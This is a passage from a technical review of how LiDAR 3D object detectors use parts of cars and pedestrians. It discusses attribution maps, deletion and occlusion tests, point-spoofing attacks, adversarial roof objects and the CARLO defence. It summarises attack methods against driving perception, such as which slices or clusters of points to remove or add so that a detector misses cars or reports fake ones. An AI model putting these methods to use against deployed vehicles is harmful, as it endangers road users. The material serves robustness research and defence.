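Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input i is

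IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

In the plate example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), the plate's full contribution. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the output at the inputs' actual values minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

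Even with completeness, a part's score can differ from the drop in confidence when that part is removed. Like OccAM with a keep-probability of 0.5, Integrated Gradients can give the same scores whether a detector needs both the roof edge and the A-pillar or can detect the car from either one alone. If x₁ and x₂ stand for the two parts and both equal 1, each part scores 0.5 whether the confidence is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) or x₁x₂. But removing the roof edge alone makes the detector miss the car only in the second case. A removal test is therefore needed before a high score can be called reliance.

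The result also depends on the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero, such as a black image. LiDAR has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Several sets of plausible axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path in advance.

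### Saliency-LiDAR

Saliency-LiDAR applies Integrated Gradients to whole driving scenes. *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (You, Hau and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version, and *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, by three of the same four researchers, contains the fuller study.

The method takes the points in a region 1.5 times the size of a labelled car's box. For its baseline, it moves them all to the corner of the region nearest the sensor, keeping their heights. It then returns them to their true positions in 25 equal steps, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. At each step, it finds the predicted box that best matches the region and computes the gradients for that box. Halfway through, the car has its full height but half its normal length and width. No sensor would record such a car, so the objection to OccAM's scattered fragments applies here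 too.

It then rotates the cars to a common heading, divides each region into 64 by 32 cells seen from above, each about 10 cm wide, and adds up the point scores in each cell. Adding the maps for many cars gives one map for the whole class. The method took about 52 seconds per scene, no faster than OccAM, though on an older graphics card.

For cars 5 to 8 m ahead, most of the positive scores lay along the edges of the box, with weaker and negative scores near the centre. PointPillars' map was strongest at the left corner, and SECOND's formed an L along the edges.

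These patterns may reflect where the points are more than how the detectors use them. A sensor outside a car can see at most two of its sides, and from above, two adjoining sides form an L. The sides are nearly vertical, so a cell at the edge collects points from the sill to the roof. Since the method adds up scores without dividing by the number of points, these cells would have high totals even if every point counted equally. The view from above also doesn't separate a roof from a door, so the maps neither support nor contradict OccAM's findings on roofs and pillars.

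### Removing the highest-ranked slices

The same study checked its maps by dividing the enlarged region into frustums one degree wide (vertical slices of the scene as seen from the sensor) and removing every point in some of them. For PointPillars on KITTI, removing the 30 highest-ranked slices reduced recall on cars at 5 to 8 m to zero. When slices were chosen at random, recall reached zero only after all 50 in the region were removed. Shifting the points along their rays instead of removing them made almost no difference.

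The team also compared its map-guided choice of slices with two earlier methods that disturb the centre of the object. With 20 slices on nuScenes, the map-guided choice hid 96.6% of cars, while the earlier methods hid 78.3% and 73.5%. The gap on KITTI was about 30 percentage points. For pedestrians up to 20 m away, three map-guided slices hid 97.0%, and three central slices hid about 74%. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* concludes that modern detectors draw most of their evidence from a small subset of regions.

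### Thirty slices can cover a whole car

If a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide is straight ahead with its centre 6.5 m from the sensor, its near face is about 4.5 m away and spans about 20 degrees. Even with the centre at 5 m, the car spans only 29 degrees. Removing 30 well-placed slices can therefore delete every point on the car.

A random choice also draws slices from the margins of the enlarged region. If the region spans 50 slices, deleting 30 at random leaves 40% of the car's slices intact on average. The difference between 30 and 50 could therefore mean only that the map shows where the car is. Schinagl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their random deletions inside the detected box.

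Removing fewer points is a better test of concentration. The team tried this on KITTI using two maps, one made with the usual baseline and one made with a baseline that gathered the points at the sensor.

| Slices removed | Cars hidden, baseline at nearest corner | Cars hidden, baseline at sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| 30 | 99.2% | 98.9% |

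The choice of baseline hardly mattered. But removing the ten highest-ranked slices, about half the width of the car in the example, made the detector miss little more than a quarter of the cars. Removing the next ten made it miss another 61%. If a few slices carried most of the evidence, removing the first ten should have caused most of the misses. The results seem more consistent with a detector that can use many parts of a car and fails once nearly all of them are gone.

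The results for distant cars and pedestrians need the same scrutiny, because a few slices can contain nearly all of the object. Five slices hid 94.5% of cars at around 25 m, but five degrees at that distance spans 2.2 m, which is wider than a car's rear. Three degrees at 10 m spans about 0.5 m, roughly the width of a pedestrian.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking matters. When the team selected the top 30 slices and spared 10 at random, removing the other 20 hid 59% of cars, compared with 88% for the top 20. However, the spared slices would often be scattered across the car, and a few separate strips may be enough to show its outline. The central removals have a similar problem, because they can leave both edges of the car in place. They suggest that the outline matters more than the middle, but a fair comparison would remove equally wide blocks with equal numbers of points.

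Other checks show that the exact position of the cells matters little when 30 slices are removed. Turning the map by 20 degrees moves a corner of the car by about 70 cm, yet the removals still hid 94% to 95% of cars. Removing slices chosen for their negative scores also hid cars, though fewer at the same budget. Removing evidence against a car should not hide it, so the sign of a cell's score evidently doesn't predict the effect of removing the slice through it. Shifting the map sideways by 20 cm had a larger effect, cutting success to 72% in one direction and 93% in the other, which the team doesn't explain.

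The 2024 study gives more direct evidence against the idea that detection relies mainly on the highest-scoring points. You et al. shifted individual points on cars by up to 2 m and compared the highest-scoring points with random ones. Shifting the 10 highest-scoring points made the detector miss 18.5% of cars, compared with 27.8% for 10 random points. The rates were 82.4% and 76.9% with 100 points, and 91.7% and 94.4% with 200. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 cars, so the differences would be between three and ten cars, too few to show that either choice was better.

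These cars normally had thousands of points, so even 200 was a small share. The damage may have come largely from stray points in new positions, so the experiment is a poor measure of reliance on the original positions. Still, if the map had identified a few crucial points, moving them should have done clearly more damage than moving random ones.

### Maps that transfer between detectors

A map made from one detector also worked on another. The table gives the share of KITTI cars hidden after 30 slices were removed.

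| Map made from | Hidden from PointPillars | Hidden from SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| SECOND | 97.6% | 88.1% |
| Both | 99.4% | 95.3% |

The maps transferred between datasets almost as well. With 20 slices, a map made from KITTI hid 96.6% of nuScenes cars from PointPillars, slightly more than the 96.0% hidden by nuScenes' own map. In the other direction, the nuScenes map hid 83.8% of KITTI cars, while KITTI's own map hid 88.4%.

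*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* attributes the transfer between detectors to vulnerabilities they share. That is possible, but SECOND's own map should then guide an attack on SECOND at least as well as PointPillars' map does, and it was 7 points worse. A simpler explanation is that all the maps largely show where a nearby car's points tend to be, which hardly depends on the detector. With 30 slices, any such map is enough to hide most cars.

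### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, offers a way to test this explanation. One check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the map. If a method's map stays much the same, the map can't show what the network learned. A related check compares the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

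The checks can mislead because their outcome depends on the test data, as Yona and Greenfeld show in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed the checks.

How a saliency method responds to random weights also seems to depend on the detector. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a smoothed version of each on three image detectors. On EfficientDet-D0, the explanations from all four methods changed greatly when the weights were randomized. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted with random weights, while Integrated Gradients did better. The scores are rough because they came from the researchers'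 own visual judgements of 15 images.

The closest test on a 3D detector used cameras rather than LiDAR. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) found that saliency maps from an untrained network differed substantially from those of the trained one. Neither Liu and colleagues nor *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* reports this check. The latter cites Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to avoid raw gradients, but Integrated Gradients, which it uses instead, also has to be checked.

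The check would be especially useful for Saliency-LiDAR. An untrained PointPillars has learned nothing about cars, but its map might still be strongest along the edges, because most of the points are there. If the left corner also stood out, that pattern would come from the scans or the method. Removing the highest-ranked slices in this map would also be a better baseline than removing random slices, since both maps would contain the same information about where the car's points are.

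## Covering or deleting chosen parts of an object

Researchers can also choose a part in advance, such as a pedestrian's head, hide it on every object, and count how many objects the detector loses. This test doesn't depend on an attribution map being right, and its result is easy to state. But the published results are harder to interpret because parts differ in size and a cover adds its own points to the scan.

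### Cubes over a pedestrian's torso, feet and head

*OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) placed cubes over the torso, feet or head of pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran six detectors on the simulated scans. The detectors had been trained on KITTI, and the team had trained them further on simulated data.

On average across the six detectors, covering the torso hid 80.4% of pedestrians, covering the feet hid 78.1%, and covering the head hid 52.3%. The detectors gave fairly similar results for the torso but differed more for the head, so the 52.3% average may be far from the result for some of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the torso and feet matter more than the head.

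Li and colleagues count a pedestrian as hidden if the detector draws no box, or if the box has an IoU below 0.1 with the labelled one. For a box of the right size to fall below 0.1, it would have to be about 1.4 m too high or too low for a pedestrian 1.75 m tall, or 49 cm to one side for one 60 cm wide. If the detector misses the feet and draws the box somewhat too short, the pedestrian does not count as hidden. The percentages therefore mostly reflect failures to find pedestrians rather than errors in measuring them. They can't be converted directly into detection rates, because a detection requires an IoU above 0.5, so a box with an IoU of 0.3 counts as neither a detection nor a successful attack.

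Some of these pedestrians might have gone undetected without a cube. In the team's other simulations, the detectors found an average of 87% of unaltered pedestrians, ranging from 76% to 96% depending on the detector and scene. If the 13% they missed all counted as hidden, covering the head would still account for another 39%. So the head matters to these detectors, even though it came last.

Li and colleagues suggest that covering the feet harms detection so much because it removes cues about contact with the ground. *Can We Remove the Ground?* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much the ground contributes to detecting cars. Deleting all the ground points lowered a detector's accuracy on cars by more than 3%, and restoring only the ground near the labelled boxes recovered the loss. The restored patches also mark where the cars are, which could have helped the detector. Pedestrian detection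 may depend on the ground more than car detection does, but a simpler explanation for the result with feet is that a cube large enough to cover both feet also hides the shins and puts a solid block where the legs should be.

### Altered bodies, altered brightness and carried objects

In the same study, the team also masked pedestrians' bodies in two ways, which they call changes to topology and connectivity, to imitate different kinds of occlusion. They changed the intensity of the returns from the body and gave pedestrians objects to carry, such as boxes and umbrellas. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians detected in one of three simulated scenes.

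| Change | PointRCNN | IA-SSD | SAFDNet | VoxelNeXt | HEDNet | PDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 87.0 | 81.3 |
| Topology | 52.1 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| Connectivity | 82.4 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 67.0 |
| Intensity | 73.6 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 69.5 |
| Carried objects | 37.6 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 21.1 |

PointRCNN and IA-SSD, the two point-based detectors, did much worse after the change in topology. The four detectors that use voxels lost between 0.2 and 7.4 percentage points. The pattern was similar in the other two scenes, where IA-SSD fell to 15.9% and 26.1% while VoxelNeXt and PDV barely changed. One plausible reason is that a voxel stays occupied when it loses some of its points, whereas a point-based detector works with individual points and the distances between them. Because the same missing points can be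 crucial to one detector and irrelevant to another, it is risky to claim that "LiDAR detectors" need a particular part of the body, even based on an average of six.

The intensity result bears more directly on shortcuts. Only the body's brightness changed, not its shape, so the correct answer stayed the same. Detection fell by 6 to 22 percentage points across the three scenes. Li and colleagues write that some detectors were unaffected by changes such as intensity, but even SAFDNet, the most robust, lost 6 to 9 points. A pedestrian's clothing should not affect whether a car detects them, so this is the kind of failure that Geirhos and colleagues describe. How much it matters on the road depends on whether real clothes produce intensities as unusual as the simulated ones.

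Carried objects reduced detection the most in every scene. In the scene shown, PointRCNN's detection rate fell from 89.6% to 37.6%, and the average over all six detectors fell from 86% to 30%. The abstract of *OBJVanish*, the later conference version, again identifies combinations of objects as the dominant factor. But a carried object hides part of the body, adds points of its own and changes the overall outline, so the results don't show which of these changes caused the drop.

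Some of the drop could also come from disagreement about what the box should include. For example, a label might cover only a person, 80 cm from front to back, while the detector's box also includes the wheelchair they are pushing and is 1.8 m long. Even if the other dimensions match exactly, the IoU is 0.44, so the box doesn't count as a correct detection, although a planner would still stop for it. This affects the results with cubes less, because there a box counts as a miss only if its IoU is below 0.1.

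### Inner and outer points

Chandorkar and colleagues divided objects by position instead of by body part. They shrank each labelled box to 0.8 of its length, width and height, keeping the centre in place. They called the points inside the smaller box "inner" and the rest "outer". They chose 0.8 because it put about half of the points in each group, on average, in both nuScenes and Waymo. They compared attacks on the two groups using PointPillars, CenterPoint and two newer detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D.

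They define success differently from Li and colleagues. An attack succeeds if the detector misclassifies the object, or classifies it correctly with a confidence below 0.15. They leave out objects that the detector had already missed in the original scan, so ordinary misses don't inflate the success rate. But a well-placed box with a confidence of 0.14 counts as a success for the attack. The threshold seems to make little difference. The average success rate of the attack that deletes points was 48.8% with a threshold of either 0.10 or 0.15, and 54.1% with a threshold of 0.25.

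For the five combinations of detector and attack that did the most damage, attacks on inner and outer points mostly had similar success rates. The exception was deletion, which did significantly more harm when it removed inner points. Chandorkar and colleagues had predicted that disturbing inner points would strongly degrade detection, because these points give volume to an object's outline, and they consider the prediction confirmed. But the similar success rates suggest that outer points matter just as much, except under deletion. Choosing the most damaging combinations also makes a difference harder to see, because the two success rates can't be far apart if an attack hides almost every object whichever group it targets.

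The deletion result does not necessarily conflict with the Saliency-LiDAR maps, which score the edges of nearby cars highest, because an "inner" point can lie away from the middle of a car as seen from above. For a car with a box 4.6 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.7 m high, the outer region is 46 cm deep at each end, 19 cm at each side, and 17 cm at the top and bottom. It contains most of the roof, the doors and the whole rear face, including the licence plate in the middle. The inner region contains much of the bonnet and windscreen, the lower parts of the A-pillars, and anything the laser reaches through the windows.

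The roof is therefore in the middle of a Saliency-LiDAR map, but Chandorkar and colleagues class its points as outer. Deleting inner points removes parts of the A-pillars, which OccAM found important for some detectors. These results can all be true, and none shows that a detector generally relies on a car's "edges" or "inside".

The deletion attack also searches for points whose loss will lower the detector's confidence. The comparison therefore covers only the most damaging points the attack could find in each region, and provides little information about the effect of losing a whole region. The two groups of points are equal in size on average, but a car seen from directly behind may have nearly all its points in the outer group. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of randomly chosen points from each region of each car.

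### Why the head ranks first in one study and last in another

Schinagl and colleagues found that the head-and-shoulder outline was the most important feature of pedestrians for every detector they analysed. But in Li and colleagues' tests with cubes, the head was the least important of three parts. Several things could explain this difference, possibly in combination.

The simplest explanation is that the cubes hid different numbers of points. With the sensor spacing used earlier for the rear of a car (0.2° by 0.4°), a head 20 cm wide and 25 cm high returns about 20 points at 10 m, and a torso 45 cm wide and 60 cm high returns about 110. Li and colleagues don't report how many points each cube hid. If these estimates are roughly right, covering the head made the detector miss 2.6% of pedestrians for every point lost, and covering the torso only 0.7%. OccAM scores individual points, so a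 head point can correctly get a higher score than a torso point even if losing the whole torso does more harm. On this reading, the two studies don't conflict.

Camera research measures more carefully how much of a person is hidden. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tests seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99%, because the usual benchmarks use only a few broad levels and define them inconsistently. Without a similar scale, the cube experiment cannot separate the effect of hiding the torso from the effect of hiding a lot of the body.

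The cubes also return points. A 30 cm cube in front of the head would return about 37 points at 10 m, nearly twice as many as the head itself. A 60 cm cube in front of the torso would return about 150 and make the person look like a box with a head and legs. The detector may then fail because of what the cube adds, and the results with carried objects fit this explanation. VoxelNeXt detected 82.9% of pedestrians after the masking that Li and colleagues call a change in topology, but only 26.2% of those carrying objects. However, the difference may arise because the masking removed much less of the body than the objects hid.

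Chandorkar and colleagues' attacks on nuScenes also show that added points can seriously harm detection. Adding points reduced the combined average precision for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 22% to 55%, depending on the detector, and deleting points reduced it by 18% to 41%. Adding points was worse for both pillar-based detectors, while deleting points was worse for CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D. But an attack's points are placed far more carefully than a cube's, so the cube's effect could be smaller.

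Schinagl and colleagues also used real scans from KITTI, while Li and colleagues used simulated ones, and the cube experiment included none of the three detectors in OccAM's main comparison. Some evidence from real photographs agrees with the simulation. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often camera-based detectors find pedestrians when particular joints are hidden or visible. The average gap was 21.1% for joints of the lower body, 12.2% for the upper body, and 4.7% for points on the head. But the amount hidden is a problem here too, because a parked car can hide most of a person's lower body at once, while someone whose face is hidden may be otherwise fully visible. Camera-based detectors may also rely on different cues from LiDAR detectors.

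The last explanation is that a cue can be distinctive without being necessary. OccAM scores a head 25 m away using masked copies of the scan that keep only about 15% of the cubes of space. Suppose a pedestrian occupies seven cubes, one for the head and shoulders and six for the rest of the body, and the detector finds the person if it sees the head cube or at least three of the other six. A masked copy without the head cube keeps three or more of the others only about 5% of the time, so detection in the masked copies depends almost entirely on whether the head cube is kept. Deleting the head from an intact scan makes no difference, because the other six cubes are enough.

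This explains why the head could have a high OccAM score even though covering it does little harm to detection. It doesn't explain the large losses from covering the torso or feet. The imaginary detector would still find every pedestrian with a covered torso, because the head is visible. Those losses must have another cause, such as the cube's own points or a rule that combines the head with other parts.

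The published results show that these six detectors don't always need the head to detect a pedestrian in CARLA, because on average nearly half the pedestrians with a covered head still had a box with some overlap. The results can't separate the effect of how many points were hidden from the effect of where they were, or the effect of losing body points from the effect of adding cube points. They also don't show whether the head would rank last in real scans. The most likely explanation for the ranking seems to be that covering the torso hides more points, since the torso is several times larger than the head, but this is a guess until someone counts them.

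### Cars and cyclists

No published study seems to have run an equivalent of the cube experiment on cars, deleting the roof, the licence plate or the wheels from a large set of real scans and reporting how recall changed. This is surprising, because attribution maps lead to specific predictions about these parts.

Several studies come close to testing the removal of chosen parts. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) includes tests on KITTI that cut clusters of neighbouring points out of objects at increasing severity, but the clusters don't correspond to named parts. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates a blind spot by removing everything in front of, behind, to the left or to the right of the car carrying the sensor, which can delete whole vehicles rather than chosen parts. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) places an object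 on a car's roof. This is realistic, since people carry furniture and sports equipment there, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the roof's own points.

Few studies have examined which parts of a cyclist detectors rely on. OccAM's maps highlight the rider's head and shoulders and the bicycle's reflectors, but no one has checked this with a deletion experiment. Chandorkar and colleagues group cyclists with pedestrians and motorcyclists. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021), disturbing randomly chosen points affected the detection of cyclists most, followed by pedestrians and then cars. The suggested reasons are that cyclists are rarer in the data and have far fewer points than cars, which doesn't show which part of a cyclist matters.

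Even camera benchmarks usually grade how much of a bicycle is hidden with subjective labels such as "low", "partial" and "heavy". *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) proposes a repeatable measure based on detecting the bicycle's parts, and a LiDAR version would be useful. Cyclists also pose a problem that cars do not, because deleting the whole bicycle leaves points that look like a pedestrian. A detector that then changes its label from cyclist to pedestrian is arguably right. A good experiment would delete only one wheel or the handlebars, and record changes of class separately from misses.

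### Comparing a part with a matched patch

A better experiment would delete a part, restore it, and then delete an equally large patch elsewhere on the same object. The difference between the two losses would estimate how much the part's location matters beyond the number of points removed.

"Equally large" should mean an equal number of points rather than an equal surface area, because patches of the same area can contain very different numbers of points. KITTI's sensor is 1.73 m above the road. If a car has a flat roof 1.5 m high that extends from 10 to 12 m away, the roof covers only about 0.2° of the sensor's vertical field of view. The sensor's rows are 0.4° apart, so at most one row of points lands on the roof. A patch of the same area on a door could contain hundreds of points, and deleting it would change the point cloud far more. The experiment should also include the roof's edge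 and rails, because some of the points loosely called roof points come from them.

The deletions should follow the sensor's lines of sight. The experimenter would outline the part from the sensor's position and remove every point in that range of directions, including any behind glass. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) separately tests ray-traced occlusion and the removal of random local clusters, though on classifiers of single objects. A matched experiment would combine the two by removing clusters shaped like real gaps.

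The cause of a gap in the points matters. *Behind the Curtain* (2021) distinguishes three reasons why parts of an object are missing from a scan: something else blocks the view, the signal fails to return, or the object blocks the view of its own far side. Deleting points without replacing them imitates a failed signal, for example from dark paint. Li and colleagues' cubes imitate an obstacle, which returns points of its own. A convertible differs from both cases because the pulses that would have hit the roof continue to the seats or the road behind.

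Some comparison patches should touch the car's outline away from the roof, such as at a bumper. The roof lies on the outline, so comparing it only with patches from the middle of a door would confuse reliance on roofs with reliance on outlines in general. Averaging the results over several patches for each car would make the comparison less dependent on any one patch.

Here is an invented example with 400 cars. The standard error of a recall p is √(p(1 − p)/400).

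| Scan | Cars found | Recall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 360 | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| Roof deleted | 240 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| Matched patch deleted | 320 | 0.80 | 0.020 |

Deleting the roof lowers recall by 0.30, while deleting the same number of points elsewhere lowers it by 0.10, a difference of 0.20. If the two deletions had used separate groups of 400 cars, the standard error of this difference would be √(0.024² + 0.020²), or about 0.032.

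However, both deletions use the same cars, so the calculation should compare the outcomes car by car. Suppose the detector misses 100 cars only when the roof is deleted, and 20 only when the matched patch is deleted. The difference is still 80 out of 400, or 0.20. Its standard error is now √(100 + 20 − 80²/400)/400, or about 0.025, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.25. The interval should be wider if the same parked car appears in several scans, because those results are not independent.

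In this example, the location of the roof clearly matters, though that alone would not make it a shortcut.

The 0.30 drop could also include cars that the detector found but whose boxes it placed too low. The experimenter should therefore recalculate recall with an IoU threshold of 0.1 instead of KITTI's 0.7. If recall without the roof were then 0.85, the detector would have found most of the cars that seemed to disappear, but given them poor boxes.

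The same design could resolve the disagreement about heads. On real scans of pedestrians, an experimenter could delete the head in one copy and an equal number of chest points in another, then repeat both tests with equally sized cubes in place of the deleted points. If deleting the head hurt detection more than deleting the chest points, OccAM's ranking would hold for intact bodies too. If the cubes made the detector miss many more pedestrians than the deletions did in both places, the cube itself would probably account for much of the high figure for the torso.

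## Adding points to see what a detector accepts as an object

Researchers have also added points to scans to see how little they must add to make a detector report a car that isn't there or miss a real one.

### Sparse cars moved close to the sensor

An earlier attack had made one detector report a car a few metres ahead using only 60 fake points, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why this worked in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They suspected that detectors accept the sparse point patterns normal for distant or partly hidden cars anywhere in the scene.

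One experiment used KITTI scans of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 m away. Each car's points were moved to 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor, with no object in between. PointPillars, PointRCNN and the detector in Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software, still reported all 200 cars. For nearly all of them, the confidence changed by less than 10%. In one case, all three detectors reported a car from 38 points at 6 m.

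The team then inserted sparse car patterns into about 15,000 KITTI scans. When a pattern had more than 60 points, each detector reported a car at the chosen place over 80% of the time.

No real car could produce these scans. The car rear described at the start of this report returns about 44 points at 50 m, in rows 35 cm apart. At 6 m, the sensor's rows of pulses are only 4 cm apart, so if the same points are placed there, about seven rows of pulses would have to pass through the bodywork between each pair of rows that hit it. Only about one pulse in 70 would stop at the car, and the rest would reach the road behind. Moving a partly hidden car into the open also creates an impossible scan, because nothing blocks the sensor's view of the missing parts.

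This is strong evidence of a shortcut. In the training scans, a sparse car is always distant, hidden or a poor reflector, so a detector gains little by checking why points are missing. Skipping that check also works on KITTI's validation scans, but it fails once the points are moved. The correct answer is also much clearer than in most deletion tests, because the scan contains pulses that passed through the supposed car. OccAM's maps showed that PointPillars can infer a car from a gap in the ground points alone, but evidently it can also report a car where there is no gap.

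The detectors' fault is that they recognise a car from a few visible points even when the rest of the car should be visible and isn't. Relying on so few points is not a fault in itself. The experiment doesn't identify any one part of the car as the shortcut, because different partly hidden cars show different parts.

Sun and colleagues offer two explanations for why detectors can overlook occlusion and point density. Convolution combines features from neighbouring cells, so the network may never connect a hidden car with an obstacle several metres in front of it. Designers also want detectors to recognise a car wherever it is, which makes the detectors insensitive to whether the car's point density matches its distance.

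Training on scans with fake patterns in them helped only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, while average precision on KITTI's hardest cars, which include the most heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%. The detectors had apparently learned to accept fewer cars with sparse points, including real ones.

### Checking whether the laser passed through the car

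The path from the sensor to any measured point must be empty, or the pulse would have stopped earlier. CARLO, a check that Sun and colleagues designed to run after any detector, uses this fact. It divides a predicted box into 25 cm cells and calculates

f = (cells that a pulse passed through) / (all cells in the box).

A real car stops pulses at its near surface, so f is low. In a sparse fake, pulses cross most of the box, so f is high. The ranges of f for KITTI's training cars and 600 fakes didn't overlap, even allowing for errors in the predicted boxes.

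This calculation takes about 100 ms per car, which is too slow for driving. A faster check computes the share of points in the frustum containing the box that lie behind the box. Points on the ground make this measure less reliable, so CARLO uses it for the obvious cases and calculates f only for the rest. Together the checks take about 8.5 ms per car.

With CARLO, the average success rate of the fakes fell to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were fake, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away. CARLO also raised PointPillars' average precision on unaltered cars of moderate difficulty from 76.9% to 78.6%, because it removed ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed that the detector had reported as a vehicle. PointRCNN's average precision barely changed. The shortcut therefore seems to cause some errors even without an attacker, though probably not many.

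The team also tried to make the network use this information. In a picture taken from the sensor's position, a hidden car appears right next to the obstacle in front of it. The team rebuilt two existing designs that combine this picture with the usual 3D features, but the networks still relied on the 3D features, and fakes succeeded as often as with the original PointPillars. A new design, which first scores every point from the sensor's viewpoint and passes the scores to the detector, reduced the success rate to 2.3%. It also lowered PointPillars' average precision on moderate-difficulty cars by almost three percentage points.

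Neither defence would work against a fake with about 1,500 well-placed points, because it would block pulses much as a real car does. Sun and colleagues accept this and suggest that the vehicle should brake in that case.

### Cargo that makes a car disappear

Added points can also make a detector miss an object. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* put a simulated object on the roofs of KITTI cars and searched for one shape that would hide as many cars as possible from a given detector. The object hid 77% of the cars that PIXOR, which uses a bird's-eye view, detected without it. It hid 58% from PointPillars and 32% from PointRCNN, which lost almost none of the cars close to the sensor. An object of the same size with a plain shape had little effect.

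These results depend on details that have little to do with roofs, so they don't confirm OccAM's ranking of the roof as important. The shape made for PIXOR hid only 8% of cars from PointPillars. In a later test by other researchers, moving the object 15 cm cut its success against PIXOR from 77% to 43%. If PIXOR mainly relied on an undisturbed roof, a shift that small should hardly matter. The experiment also didn't test an object of the same size elsewhere on the car.

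The results for everyday cargo are more informative about shortcuts, because a car carrying a canoe is still plainly a car. Before any adjustment of the objects' shapes, a canoe on the roof made PIXOR miss 27% of cars, a couch 23%, a cabinet 21%, a bicycle 20%, a table 19% and a chair 14%. In some of these misses, PIXOR may have found the car but drawn its box inaccurately, since a hit required an IoU of 0.7 seen from above.

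The team then retrained PIXOR with random objects on car roofs and searched for a new shape to fool it. The most effective shape hid only 14% of cars, and average precision on ordinary scans was 74.9%, compared with 74.4% before retraining. PIXOR could therefore learn a rule that works on loaded cars and does just as well on the benchmark. The original rule did well on the benchmark but failed on loaded cars, which closely fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut.

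### A few points around the edge

In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), Zhu, Miao and colleagues studied only where added points do harm, ignoring the object's shape. In each of 200 KITTI scans, they searched the space above one car for places where adding random four-point clusters would make the detector PIXOR miss the car. With the widest search, they hid 93% of the cars, using about five clusters on average. One or two clusters were enough in more than half of the successful cases.

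A car counts as hidden only if no box with an IoU of at least 0.1 has enough confidence, so the detectors missed these cars rather than fitting boxes to them badly. On 100 scans, the method also hid 89% of cars from F-PointNet, 74% from PointPillars and 71% from VoxelNet. Moving the clusters by up to 40 cm made almost no difference, so the detectors are sensitive to added points across whole regions around a car, not just at isolated spots.

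To map these regions, Zhu and colleagues scored 20 cm cells around 100 cars by how much harm added points did there. For both PIXOR and VoxelNet, most high scores lay around the car's edge as seen from above. The centre of the roof mattered less, perhaps because few pulses reach it. They then put four points into each of a chosen number of cells. Adding the points to the highest-scoring cells lowered PIXOR's confidence, while adding them to the lowest-scoring cells raised it slightly.

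This comparison keeps the number of points constant and changes only their position, which the cube and frustum experiments did not do. The Saliency-LiDAR maps also highlighted edges, but possibly only because most of a car's points lie there. That explanation applies less to Zhu and colleagues' maps, which make it more likely that these two detectors are sensitive to the outline.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* criticises the maps for covering only 100 cars from one dataset and for ignoring occlusion, since the added points need not be consistent with the sensor's lines of sight. The criticism is fair, but it affects the exact pattern more than the basic result. The car kept all or nearly all of its own points, so a detector should not miss it because of eight stray points nearby. Because the search looked for the worst places in each scan, we can infer little from its success rate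 about how often leaves or birds would make a detector miss a car.

Retraining worked less well here than it did for cargo. After training with random clusters around cars, PIXOR still lost 75% of them.

These detectors all date from 2019 or earlier, so the exact results may not carry over to newer ones. Li and colleagues tested mostly newer detectors on simulated pedestrians. They concluded that varying a single object does not fool detectors in general, but that combinations of objects affect most of them.

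### Fake and missing cars in newer detectors

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026) tested nine newer models on altered scans from Waymo's validation set. Some use a single scan, others combine several, and LoGoNet also uses camera images.

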